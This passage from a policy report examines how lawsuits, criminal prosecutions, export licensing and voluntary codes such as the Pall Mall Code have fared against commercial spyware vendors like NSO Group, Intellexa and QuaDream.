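This method bases the punishment on the plaintiff's loss, regardless of what the vendor earned. The damages trial concerned only NSO's use of WhatsApp's servers. Hamilton kept the jury from hearing who the 1,400 targets were, so jurors could not consider that some were journalists or activists. If a platform detects an attack quickly and repairs the damage cheaply, its loss will be small, so the punishment will be small too. The whole judgment was less than NSO's top price for a one-year licence to its WhatsApp methods, which was $6.8 million.

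Hamilton left open the possibility that later courts would allow higher damages. She expected society to form a clearer view of such surveillance over time, and another judge might then put a vendor in the third group. Until then, vendors in the Ninth Circuit's territory can treat damages of this kind as a modest business cost, in addition to their legal fees.

### Why NSO feared the injunction more

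The same order granted WhatsApp a permanent injunction that bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, reverse-engineering the app, and developing or selling technology that uses or imitates the platform. NSO must also delete the code it has for this purpose.

NSO's spokesman called the reduced damages "still disproportionately high", according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The company used much stronger language in court about the injunction, saying the order WhatsApp wanted would put its "entire enterprise at risk" and "force NSO out of business". In November 2025 it asked Hamilton to suspend the injunction during its appeal, calling the harm "potentially existential" and noting that deleted code could not be restored, according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*. In a court filing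 quoted in *Meta alleges NSO violated spyware injunction with new WhatsApp attacks*, NSO said Pegasus had made up all of its sales in 2025.

NSO had these fears even though it insisted that it no longer used WhatsApp to get into phones. Pegasus also collects WhatsApp messages from phones it has infected, and NSO's lawyers acknowledged that it had never stopped doing so. NSO complained that the injunction appeared to forbid this collection too, even if it never involved WhatsApp's servers, while its competitors could go on as before. WhatsApp has over 3 billion users, and an intelligence agency would pay much less for spyware that could not read their messages.

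NSO had a reason to exaggerate the harm. Before granting an injunction, an American judge must weigh the hardship to each side, and a company that wants an injunction suspended must show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Hamilton gave NSO's argument little weight and refused the suspension in December 2025. NSO was still in business the following autumn, months after the injunction took effect. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the company was able to survive the injunction or did not fully comply with it.

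Two parts of Hamilton's reasoning could help other plaintiffs. She accepted that defeating a company's encryption harms its business if it sells privacy, and that the harm isn't limited to misuse of its servers. Other encrypted services could make the same argument. She also cited NSO's place on the Entity List when she decided the injunction served the American public interest, so the blacklisting helped the lawsuit.

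NSO's secrecy made it harder to show that Pegasus helps police catch criminals and terrorists, because much of the company's own evidence was under seal. Its expert had never seen Pegasus in use and knew nothing about NSO's clients. He relied on newspaper articles and other public material for what he knew of the spyware's successes. NSO then asked Hamilton to disregard newspaper reports of abuse as unverified, and she disregarded the press reports from both sides.

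The injunction is narrower than the one WhatsApp requested. It covers WhatsApp but not Facebook, Instagram or Meta's other services, because Hamilton had no evidence about attacks on them. It does not bind foreign governments, which were not parties to the case, and NSO's spokesman welcomed the fact that customers would continue to use its technology. Hamilton also struck a clause requiring NSO to certify its compliance, partly because she expected it to cause more litigation during the appeal.

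### The failed contempt motion

Smalley reported in *Judge rules that NSO cannot continue to install spyware via WhatsApp* that Hamilton had delayed the injunction for up to 45 days so that NSO could turn to the Ninth Circuit. The injunction became enforceable on 28 January 2026. On 8 June, Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had started violating the injunction almost immediately.

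The Wire's *Meta Says NSO Continued Pegasus Operations Despite WhatsApp Injunction, Seeks Contempt Ruling* (2026) reports that Meta found at least 23 accounts and 34 groups on WhatsApp that it linked to NSO, all created after the injunction took effect. More than 20 of the groups seemed to be for testing or demonstrating spyware, and many had names such as "Tests in Guinea 25.02.2026". One account allegedly sent a photograph of a desk mat with NSO's logo. Meta also blamed NSO for two rounds of malicious links, in February and April, that would have tried to install malware on the phone of anyone who clicked. According to Jungco (2026), in *Meta*, this campaign targeted fewer than ten people, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon.

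Meta asked for daily fines that would rise until NSO complied, a list of every WhatsApp account and internet address NSO was using, and sworn certificates from its two top executives. Meta expected NSO to blame its customers for the links, and argued that the injunction covers the infrastructure NSO provides no matter who sends the message. This reading is plausible because NSO sets up much of that infrastructure for its customers, but it is contestable because the injunction exempts those customers.

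NSO replied that WhatsApp had not adequately connected any of this activity to the company. According to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026), WhatsApp answered that NSO designs its operations to hide that connection, for instance by sending its traffic through anonymous relays.

Hamilton denied the motion on 16 October 2026. A finding of contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than the usual civil test of which side is more likely to be right. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp relied entirely on one Meta engineer, Andrew Blaich, who stated that the accounts matched technical and behavioural patterns Meta associated with NSO's testing and had connections to servers NSO controlled. WhatsApp withheld the specifics because it feared they would help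 spyware companies avoid detection, a choice Hamilton called "a calculated risk". *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) also identifies these withheld details as the weak point in WhatsApp's case. Hamilton's ruling that WhatsApp did not prove its claim does not establish that NSO obeyed the injunction.

WhatsApp had won the injunction without revealing its methods. At a hearing in August 2025, Blaich and a second witness testified that NSO was still using WhatsApp for research and development that April. NSO's lawyers said they needed documents before they could properly question the two. Hamilton struck the testimony from the record because NSO's own admissions were enough without it. In her order, she agreed that NSO's silence about how it collected messages unfairly left WhatsApp to work this out. By 2026 there were no such admissions to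 use, so WhatsApp had to prove what NSO was doing.

Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry", and that foreign intelligence services and criminals could also learn from them. Her worry is reasonable, but Hamilton also had good reason to want more evidence. A court could punish the wrong party if it fines a company based on claims by its opponent's employee without letting the company examine the basis for them. Keeping the evidence from the public would not fully resolve the conflict, since NSO's side would still need to see it to respond.

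NSO is appealing the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages. In mid-2026 the parties were still submitting written arguments, according to the Knight Institute, which filed a brief on the danger spyware poses to the press. Hamilton has said NSO did not make a strong case for overturning the liability ruling, though she was assessing an appeal against her own decision. If NSO wins on liability, that would remove the basis for both the damages and the injunction.

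### Apple and the journalists of El Faro

Apple faced the same problem of proof and gave up earlier, dropping its own suit against NSO in September 2024. It said that continuing would risk exposing "vital security information" and argued that other vendors had partly taken NSO's place. Apple, like WhatsApp, had ample money and good evidence, so legal fees were probably not the deciding factor. The case ended without a ruling on whether NSO had broken the law by attacking iPhones.

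Spyware's targets have had less success in court than WhatsApp. In November 2022, journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, sued NSO in the same federal court district where WhatsApp won. Pegasus had infected their phones at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The Institute, which represents them, describes the case as the first by journalists against NSO in an American court.

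Almost four years after El Salvador-based journalists sued NSO Group, no court has decided whether the company is liable to them. Judge James Donato first dismissed the case, ruling that it belonged in a court abroad. CyberScoop's *Judges strike skeptical note of NSO Group’s argument to dismiss case* describes it as one of many in which spyware victims have run into jurisdictional obstacles. In July 2025 a divided Ninth Circuit panel revived the suit, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *El Salvador-Based Reporters Revive Spying Suit Against NSO Group* (2025). The district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026, and the journalists plan another appeal.

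Hamilton's order quotes a 2025 decision in a different spyware case, which said that every court to consider the question has found that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute, applies outside the United States. But a victim abroad must also persuade an American judge to hear a dispute between foreigners and a foreign company. This was much easier for WhatsApp because it is an American company and NSO had used its servers.

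Maria Villegas Bravo of EPIC, an American privacy group, gave her 2025 analysis of the WhatsApp verdict the hopeful title *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*. The verdict is one very strong example of that claim, but WhatsApp's case reached the merits partly because its evidence and funding were unusually good. Its success is therefore little guide to how weaker cases would end.

### Criminal cases in Europe

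A prosecutor can seize documents and summon witnesses, which few victims can do for themselves. On 26 February 2026 a Greek court convicted Tal Dilian and three other executives linked to Intellexa over the use of Predator. Their offences were hacking into computers, violating personal data and breaching the confidentiality of communications. Rijtano calls it the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. One victim, the journalist Thanasis Koukakis, had waited almost five years for the conviction.

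The four people convicted in Greece face up to eight years in prison, but their sentences are suspended while they appeal. The people who ordered the surveillance remain unidentified. The case shows that a court can convict spyware sellers without first establishing who their customer was. This is useful because governments are usually unwilling to say what they bought, but it leaves the customer free to buy from another seller.

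Rijtano found that no other European country had secured a criminal conviction by November 2026. Authorities in Spain and Hungary cite national security and refuse to tell victims even basic facts about who spied on them and why. Israel also blocked Spain's judicial investigation into Pegasus, according to an *El País* report cited by Access Now and its partners. In Italy, a parliamentary committee found that the intelligence services had acted lawfully when they targeted three activists, who dispute the justification. None of these governments has an obvious interest in a full investigation of its own agencies.

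Poland moved slowly even after a change of government. Krzysztof Brejza was running the opposition's election campaign when Pegasus infected his phone. The Central Anticorruption Bureau had requested the surveillance. Brejza says the attackers obtained 85,000 messages covering ten years. State television then broadcast altered versions of his conversations. Prosecutors announced charges in December 2026. If these lead to convictions, Poland will have punished users of spyware, whereas Greece punished sellers.

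In 2023, the European Parliament recommended help for victims, including an EU fund for legal costs and an independent laboratory that would examine phones and produce evidence for courts. The laboratory would give individuals some of the technical proof that WhatsApp gets from its own engineers. Three years later, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the Parliament's inquiry, told Rijtano that nothing had come of the recommendations.

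Prosecutors have had an easier time with people who work where they can be arrested. The United States imprisoned Peter Williams, who stole exploits from his American employer. It sanctioned the Russian broker that bought them, but had no realistic prospect of arresting anyone at the broker's offices in Russia.

### Taking pirated copies of Cobalt Strike offline

Criminals, including ransomware gangs, had been using pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a testing tool, to control computers they had broken into. In March 2023 Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's maker Fortra, and an association through which health organisations share security warnings obtained an order from a federal court in New York. Their suit named no individuals because they did not know who the criminals were. They relied partly on copyright, because the pirated copies used the two companies' code without permission.

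The order allowed the partners to take over domains that the criminals were using and to get hosting companies to disconnect servers. They could repeat this as new servers appeared. In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent over two years and that the partners had seized more than 200 domains. It also reported that pirated copies now stayed online for less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks elsewhere.

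That is a much larger reported effect than any lawsuit has had on spyware. But Fortra has an interest in showing that it polices its product, and it can count only the copies it recognises. Police also contributed. In June 2024 an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took down 593 internet addresses associated with unauthorised copies. Criminals can also switch to other tools, so a fall in pirated Cobalt Strike does not show that break-ins fell by as much, or at all.

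The approach suits a tool that its maker no longer controls, because the maker still owns the copyright and wants to stop the misuse. It would work less well against Pegasus, whose maker deliberately supplies it to customers. The approach also depends on hosting companies obeying an American court or cooperating voluntarily. But Microsoft and Fortra only needed enough evidence to show that a server was running a pirated copy. They did not have to prove who the criminals were or obtain an admission from them. Criminals rarely come to court to dispute such evidence, so the companies also had less reason to fear a demand to reveal their methods.

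### Who can win

Ní Aoláin and Jones want victims to be able to sue vendors, but so far the people with the best claim to compensation have had the least success. WhatsApp could show harm to its business in California, had records of traffic through its servers, and could pay for seven years of litigation. The El Faro journalists rely on lawyers from a university institute and an outside firm. An American judge may decide that people like them should sue in their own country, where the government may be the suspected spy and can keep the evidence secret.

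Platforms will not always sue on their users' behalf. Apple's interests changed within a few years, and WhatsApp sued over its servers, so the judgment does not compensate the people who were hacked. A platform also has to weigh the value of a case against the risk of exposing its detection methods, because revealing a method to catch one vendor may leave it unable to detect several others.

Courts could reduce that cost by making the defendant provide more of the proof. Once a vendor has lost a case, a judge could require it to certify its compliance and disclose the accounts it uses, much as Meta asked in 2026. A neutral expert could examine both sides' technical evidence in confidence. NSO's record of limited disclosure suggests that certificates alone would not be enough. A vendor with no property or staff in the United States might ignore these demands, but NSO has more to lose because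 it has American owners and wants American customers.

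## Did export licensing stop sales to abusive buyers?

A court can act against a spyware vendor only after somebody has been hacked. Export licensing is meant to work earlier, because the seller must get its government's permission before a sale. On paper, it covers almost the whole trade. In *Export Controls and Spyware*, a study for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta (2025) counted 188 makers of spyware and other covert surveillance tools, about 95 per cent of them in states that apply the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

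### What the 2013 control covers

The Wassenaar states added spyware to their export control list in December 2013, after the revelations that followed the Arab Spring. Their text first defines "intrusion software", which must be made to avoid detection by products such as antivirus programs or to defeat protections such as a phone's sandbox. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal course of a program so that the device runs outside instructions. Most spyware and many exploits fit this definition.

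But the control requires a licence for products built to work with intrusion software, as Just Security pointed out, and not for the intrusion software itself. The 2013 wording covered systems and software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communication with it. For Pegasus, that would include the control panel and the delivery servers, but not the program on the target's phone. One advantage is that people who travel with infected phones do not become exporters of a controlled product.

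A separate entry covered the "technology" required to develop intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means technical knowledge, so this entry covered much of what the first part had left out. An exploit writer's main skill is knowing how to get past a device's protections, and security researchers share such knowledge across borders all the time.

Researchers thought the text covered several of their everyday activities. Someone who finds a flaw often writes a working exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, then sends the exploit to the manufacturer, which may be abroad. Penetration testers use software that generates and delivers exploits. Antivirus firms run captured malware in closed test systems that communicate with it, so a literal reading covered even these systems.

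In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, the computer scientist Bratus (2015) attributed the problem to the drafters' attempt to define a class of technology by what it does, regardless of purpose, so that officials would not have to judge intentions. He argued that this fails for software because an exploit that a tester runs with permission can be identical to one that a spy runs without it.

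Some people in the debate thought the text was too broad, but Access Now compared the new controls with the technical documentation of existing products and found the controls narrowly tailored. Their reach in practice depended on how each government interpreted them.

### The American proposal and its withdrawal

The United States chose a broad reading. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export licensing office, proposed a rule that would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The draft expressly included penetration testing products and counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology.

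The bureau said it would favour exports to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries, to business partners in certain allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It would judge other applications case by case, weighing human rights among other factors. But by default it would refuse any product with zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder deep inside a system. It could also ask applicants for their source code. The bureau acknowledged that it did not know what effect the rule would have, and asked companies whether it would harm legitimate research.

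The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* reports that some commenters described a researcher who discovers a flaw in a foreign company's product and cannot warn the company until a licence arrives. EFF (2015) and others proposed in joint comments that the control on technology apply only to transfers to governments, or for military or police purposes, and asked for clear Know Your Customer guidance.

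The US government dropped the draft later that year and went back to the other Wassenaar states to change the text. Chatham House thinks the episode shows both how far US export law reaches and how strong the US technology industry's lobbying is.

The new wording, agreed in 2016 and 2017, changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", which makes it easier to exclude a test system that only communicates with malware. Explanatory notes also exempted vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw so that somebody can fix it) and cyber incident response from the control on technology.

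The notes did not exempt penetration testing tools or exploits as such. Bromley and Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (2026) quotes a government official who said that exploits still need a licence unless they are connected to disclosure. A company that sells exploits for use in spyware told them the same. It is still unclear whether a tester needs a licence for an exploit written to check a client's defences if the tester never reports the flaw to the product's maker. Only Britain has published guidance specifically on these entries, and that guidance dates from 2015.

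The United States adopted the control in October 2021 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the Wassenaar decision (Mohawk Global, *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March*, 2022). A broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets companies send controlled items to most destinations without a licence, but they still need one for countries that raise national security or weapons concerns (WorldECR, *BIS publishes interim rule on surveillance / cybersecurity products*, 2021). Exporters also cannot use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use the item on a system without its owner's authorisation. This condition is close to the permission test that Shires proposed three years later.

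In *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, Korzak (2025) concludes that governments should not rely on a single instrument, because a dispute over it can stop progress everywhere. Licensing officials traditionally weighed the profit from a sale against the risk to security. The spyware control added two considerations: network defenders' work and the human rights of people a buyer might spy on. For several years, the American debate focused on the defenders' objections and largely neglected human rights. Europe had meanwhile adopted the control, so the two largest Western markets applied different rules.

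The delay probably let few American spyware sales through. Bromley and Maletta found 43 spyware makers, of which only one was in the United States, compared with 11 in Israel, nine in Italy and five in India. The delay did more harm by taking up years in which governments rewrote the text instead of agreeing on which buyers to refuse.

### Europe's catch-all clause

The EU added the 2013 control to its own list in 2014 and replaced its export law in 2021. The new regulation applies directly in every member state, but national authorities still decide on each licence. When the buyer is an army, a security service or a similar body, they must consider the EU's criteria for arms exports. Under these criteria, a state should refuse a licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the product for internal repression. Since April 2025 the criteria have also covered products that might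 "facilitate" repression, which helps officials because spyware usually contributes to an arrest or an assault indirectly. National authorities do not have to apply this test when the buyer is a private company, even one that will run the spyware for a government.

Any list leaves out products that fall just short of its technical descriptions. Article 5 of the regulation, the catch-all clause, is meant to close that gap by covering unlisted products that are specially designed for covert surveillance and may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. A licensing authority can tell an exporter that a sale needs a licence on these grounds. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must inform the authority.

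As of March 2026, Bromley and Brockmann knew of no case in which either had happened. They suggest the clause's framing may be the reason. An official has to show both that the product was designed for covert surveillance and that the buyer may intend to abuse it, while an exporter has to volunteer information that could cost it a sale.

Britain has had more success with a simpler test. In 2022 it extended its own catch-all to unlisted items for the military, police or intelligence services of countries under an arms embargo, and added China to the list of those countries. Officials need to know who the buyer is, but do not have to predict whether the buyer will use the item for repression. A British official told Bromley and Brockmann that the government had used this power on several types of surveillance technology. The power does not cover buyers in countries without an embargo.

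### What the European figures show

Bromley and Maletta compiled the EU's published figures for 2015 to 2022. The first three columns of numbers below show licences, except for 2022, where they show applications. The last column shows refusals for all types of surveillance tool combined.

| Year | Mobile phone interception | Internet traffic surveillance | Intrusion software | Refusals, all types |
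|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 98 | 10 | 7 | no data |
| 2016 | 111 | 3 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | 168 | 8 | 16 | 34 |
| 2018 | 127 | 20 | 13 | no data |
| 2019 | 31 | 5 | 8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 32 |
| 2021 | 96 | 1 | 11 | 35 |
| 2022 | 216 | 16 | 20 | 37 |

European governments do refuse sales. In 2017, the only year with a breakdown of refusals by type, authorities granted 16 licences for intrusion software and refused 13, or about 45 per cent of the cases they decided. For phone interception equipment, they granted 168 and refused 20, or about 11 per cent. In 2019, they refused 81 surveillance exports and approved 44.

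Refusals are much rarer in dual-use trade as a whole. Mulassano reports in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that EU states blocked 487 transactions of all kinds in 2024 and granted 18,549 specific licences. That suggests a refusal rate under 3 per cent, although the year is different and the two totals may not be exactly comparable.

The figures are much weaker evidence that licensing kept spyware from abusive governments. They are grouped by product type, and the intrusion software category includes advanced penetration testing tools and exploits as well as spyware, so a year with 20 applications might include only a few for spyware like Predator. Only 14 of the 27 member states supplied data for 2022. The EU also publishes the types of technology and the destinations separately, as Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns* notes,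 so readers cannot tell which country received what.

Licensing statistics miss some deals. A company may drop a deal after an official hints that a licence will be refused, which would make licensing look less effective than it is. A company may also sell a product without applying for a licence because it believes the product is not on the control list. EU states reported two licences or applications for digital forensics tools in 2021 and 2022, although at least 15 companies in the EU make them.

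The figures also don't show whether refused buyers bought elsewhere. A government that Germany refuses may buy from Israel, India, China or another EU country the next month, and no licensing authority publishes what refused buyers went on to use.

### Sales that governments approved

The main evidence against licensing is the exports that governments are known to have approved. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa to export Predator to Madagascar, according to press reports that Bromley and Maletta cite. The sale went through the licensing process as designed, and the spyware still went to a country whose human rights record critics consider poor.

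Human Rights Watch's *European Union Surveillance Technology Sold to Rights Violators* (2026) concludes that the EU has failed to stop its members from exporting to governments known for spying on activists and journalists. Poland sold interception systems to Rwanda, which has used digital surveillance against dissidents at home and abroad, and Czech surveillance equipment went to Somalia, Egypt and Iraq, according to Ara's *EU states export surveillance technology to countries that violate human rights*. Sweden classified a company's phone extraction tools as police equipment rather than surveillance equipment, which let it declare no surveillance exports. The biggest exporters, including France, Germany, Italy and Greece, withheld their data. Most of these cases involve tools other than spyware, but the same authorities decide on export licences for both.

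The European Commission has begun an evaluation of the whole regulation, the European Commission (2026) announced in June.

### Israel's licences

Israel matters more than any EU country because so many vendors are based there. It is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies the Wassenaar list through its own law. However, Korzak judges Israel's controls on intrusion software to be less strict than those agreed in 2013.

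Under a 2007 law, an Israeli vendor generally needs one licence from the defence ministry to market a product abroad and another to export it. The ministry can attach conditions or withdraw its approval. Licensing gives the ministry a detailed view of the trade. It can approve a customer, limit where the customer may spy, and stop later deliveries. The power to stop deliveries matters for a product like Pegasus, which depends on its maker's continuing support.

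In November 2021, Calcalist reported that Israel's defense ministry had cut the list of countries where Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Most of the remaining countries were Western democracies. Morocco, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were among those removed. The next month, the ministry required buyers to declare that they would use the tools only against terrorism and serious crime, and specified that criticism of the government did not count as either.

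The cut is the clearest case of a government using licensing to narrow the trade, and it appears to have hurt vendors. Calcalist named the loss of export licences as one reason for Candiru's decline. But the cut came weeks after the United States had put NSO and Candiru on the Entity List, and after years of reports about abuse in several of the countries removed. Israel could have refused these buyers all along, and it seems to have done so when the sales began to damage its relations with the United States.

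Israel had also used approvals to gain diplomatic support. The New York Times reported in January 2022 that Mexico and Panama shifted towards Israel in UN votes after they obtained Pegasus, and that the spyware helped bring about Israel's 2020 agreements with Arab states. When the defence ministry declined to renew Saudi Arabia's licence that year, the newspaper reported, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman called Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, and the service soon resumed. The votes are weak evidence, since governments have many reasons for changing their votes. The Saudi account is stronger because it describes a licensing decision and its reversal.

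Diplomacy could also lead Israel to refuse a sale. It reportedly kept Pegasus from Ukraine because it did not want to anger Russia. According to the reporting, neither this decision nor the Saudi one depended mainly on how the customer would treat its own citizens.

### QuaDream and the Cypriot company

A vendor that expects to be denied an export license can try to sell from another country. QuaDream, an Israeli maker of iPhone spyware whose founders included former NSO employees, sold through InReach, a company registered in Cyprus in 2017. Accounts differ on whether InReach was a subsidiary or a partner. According to Citizen Lab's 2023 investigation, InReach's purpose was to promote QuaDream's products outside Israel, and the arrangement became known largely through a legal dispute between the two companies. Press reports described the arrangement as a way around Israeli export controls.

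This is the simplest form of jurisdiction hopping, in which the engineers stay where they are and a company in another country signs the contract with the customer. Officials in the engineers' country never rule on the real buyer if they regard the sale as foreign or check only the transfer to the foreign company. Citizen Lab found signs of QuaDream systems operating from ten countries, including Mexico, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan. It is not known which of these customers bought through Cyprus.

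QuaDream's move to Cyprus left it subject to export controls, because Cyprus is in the EU and exports from there need a licence under EU law. A vendor gains from such a move if the second government is more willing to approve the sale or less likely to notice it. Because 95 per cent of surveillance companies are in states that apply the Wassenaar list, differences between licensing offices probably matter more than gaps in the list's coverage.

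Outsiders often can't find out which office was responsible. In 2019 Novalpina Capital, the investment firm that then controlled NSO, claimed that the company had received export licences from Bulgaria and Cyprus, but both governments denied it.

Under EU rules, a company needs no licence to send most listed surveillance tools from one member state to another, so it can transfer a product to a colleague in a more lenient country and apply for an export licence there. Member states tell one another about refusals, which should make this harder. Bromley and Maletta recommend requiring licences for transfers within the EU as well.

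Some spyware companies have left the countries that participate in the Wassenaar Arrangement. After the arrangement added a control on intrusion software, the German vendor FinFisher reportedly moved the affected work to offices in non-participating countries. Other spyware companies stayed and complied.

A sale can also fall outside export licensing without the seller relocating. Export law developed around goods that cross a border, and governments disagree on whether it covers a foreign customer's use of software that stays on the seller's servers. Hackers-for-hire may send their clients only stolen emails, not software. Germany has extended its controls to technical support for surveillance tools it has already allowed to be exported, and Switzerland has a separate law on private security services abroad that may cover some hacking for states.

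### Records, leverage and the duty to ask

Supporters of licensing do not claim that it stops every bad sale. Bromley and Maletta value it partly because an application records the product, the purchaser, the final user and the intended use. The exporter therefore has to find out who the buyer is, and can be prosecuted for giving a false answer or exporting without a licence. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Such a sale might have been legal if no licence had been required.

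The records help outsiders much less, because few governments publish them. Britain and Switzerland release enough detail to identify licences for surveillance tools, and Switzerland also identifies refusals. Elsewhere, journalists have had to use freedom of information requests. A government that wants to act can still use unpublished records, but outsiders can't use them to put pressure on a reluctant one.

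The leverage that licensing gives a government also depends on its willingness to use it. Israel's ministry could stop NSO's deliveries to Saudi Arabia and then allow them again after a phone call. A licence can even tie the state more closely to the seller. One European maker of network surveillance systems told SIPRI that export control had advantages, including the chance of more political and economic support from its government.

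In *Bringing Technology Back into Spyware Regulations*, Sheniak thinks licensing decisions are too crude because officials usually either permit or prohibit a sale. He proposes a scale that would rate a tool by how much data it collects, how independently it operates and how easily it could spread, and weigh that rating against the politics of the buyer's country. This might help an office that lacks technical staff. It would not have changed the decision to allow the sale to Saudi Arabia, because by all accounts the officials understood the product and their prime minister wanted the sale.

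Export licensing has stopped some sales, including at least 13 sales of intrusion software from the EU in 2017 and probably many from Israel after 2021. Its effect depended mostly on what the licensing government wanted. This seriously limits its use against spyware abuse, because licensing governments often buy these tools themselves, want their local firms to prosper, and can trade access to the tools for favours.

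### Writing a rule for a technology that defenders share

Attackers and defenders use the same technology, so a rule that ignored intentions covered both. The drafters had tried to avoid making the rule depend on the purpose of the work, but the exemptions added in 2017 depend on it. In Axios' *When governments turn spyware on citizens* (2018), Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped the State Department renegotiate the text, said that export controls on software had been "hard to do with surgical precision" for 20 years.

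Each condition added to narrow the technical description protects some defenders but also gives vendors another way to build a product that falls outside the list, as some makers of forensic tools appear to have done. The EU's catch-all clause has not closed that gap and apparently has not yet been used.

In 2015, EFF proposed basing controls on the buyer instead. Britain's catch-all and the later American exception also depend heavily on who the customer is and where they are. Such rules leave most researchers alone, because they rarely sell to foreign intelligence services. But the rules require sellers to know their real customers, whose identities resellers and companies like InReach can hide.

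## Do voluntary codes hold when governments are the customers?

Governments that license spyware exports often buy spyware themselves, and a large customer can refuse to buy from firms whose conduct it dislikes. Since 2023, several groups of governments have promised to buy and use intrusion tools responsibly. These promises are voluntary, except for an American executive order that binds federal agencies.

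### The American order and the joint statement

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14093* on 27 March 2023. It bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant counterintelligence or security risks to the US government, or a significant risk of improper use by a foreign government or foreign person, for example to target Americans or abuse human rights.

An agency may buy and use commercial spyware once it has itself determined that the product poses no significant risk of these kinds (Crowell & Moring, *Spy Games*, 2023). The order doesn't cover spyware that the government writes itself, and doesn't mention state or local police. Because the misuse test concerns use by foreigners, an agency can pass it without showing that its own officers will use the spyware properly. Other American law, such as the constitutional limits on searches, has to govern their conduct.

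Three days later, the United States and ten other governments issued a joint statement. They promised to set safeguards on their own use of spyware, act to prevent exports to buyers likely to misuse it, and share information more closely. The statement sets no penalties for breaking these promises. It had 23 signatories by early 2025, according to CyberScoop.

### What the Pall Mall Code asks of governments

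Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 at Lancaster House in London, as RUSI's *Paris, Pall Mall and a Code of Practice for Cyber Capabilities* recounts. States, companies and civil society groups signed a non-binding declaration there. The code for states followed at a second conference, in Paris in April 2025. (Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* dates the code to 2024, the year the process began.)

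*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) has four principles, each with a list of practices:

- **Accountability** means having national rules on intrusion tools, weighing the risk of internal repression in export licensing, imposing costs on those responsible for abuse, and helping victims.
- **Precision** means using the tools only where necessary for lawful purposes, such as national security or investigating serious crime.
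- **Oversight** means recording who authorised each use and having an independent body review it. It also covers former officials who might sell their hacking skills, as the Americans in Project Raven did.
- **Transparency** means learning who the vendors are and what they supply, and being open about how the government buys and licenses the tools.

The code's wording is much firmer on using intrusion tools than on buying them. Signatories commit to "ensuring" that their use of these tools does not violate human rights. Under one of the four practices meant to reward responsible sellers, signatories are to assess government vendors on cybersecurity and respect for human rights. Under the other three, which include barring irresponsible vendors from government contracts, they undertake only to explore opportunities. The Know Your Vendor and Know Your Customer requirements have the same qualification.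 Of the code's 47 practices, 17 begin with "exploring".

The code does not ban any purchases or set any deadlines. A government could therefore sign it, keep buying from a vendor with a record of abuse, and truthfully say it was exploring ways to exclude such firms.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Twenty-one governments supported the code on the day it launched, according to the French Foreign Ministry. The United States and Romania joined within weeks. Finland, South Korea, Latvia and Belgium followed, bringing the total to 27 by October 2025, according to the British government's page for *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*.

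Israel and India have not signed the code. Together they have 16 of the world's 43 spyware makers, by SIPRI's count. Italy, which has nine, has signed. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Spain, where researchers or journalists have documented spyware use, have not signed, nor has Cyprus, where QuaDream's partner InReach was registered. Australia and Canada joined the American statement in 2023 but have not signed the code.

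Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026). If that is right, the signatories make up little more than a quarter of the countries with access. Recorded Future's data suggest that most countries using commercial tools have limited oversight of them. Many of the governments that most need the code's oversight rules have therefore probably not signed it.

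Some signatories have poor records on spyware. Greece had licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar. Hungary has refused to tell victims basic facts about who spied on them. In August 2025, four months after Hungary signed, Recorded Future reported that Candiru servers linked to the country were very likely still active. The servers do not prove that the Hungarian government was the customer, but a signatory that took the transparency principle seriously could offer an explanation.

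Nobody keeps a reliable record of what signatories have changed. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told Starks that countries were taking steps at home but had no "clear and coherent way to track that". Bromley and Brockmann, both outside researchers, wrote their guide to export licensing partly to help officials in the countries that support the code.

### Guidelines for the sellers

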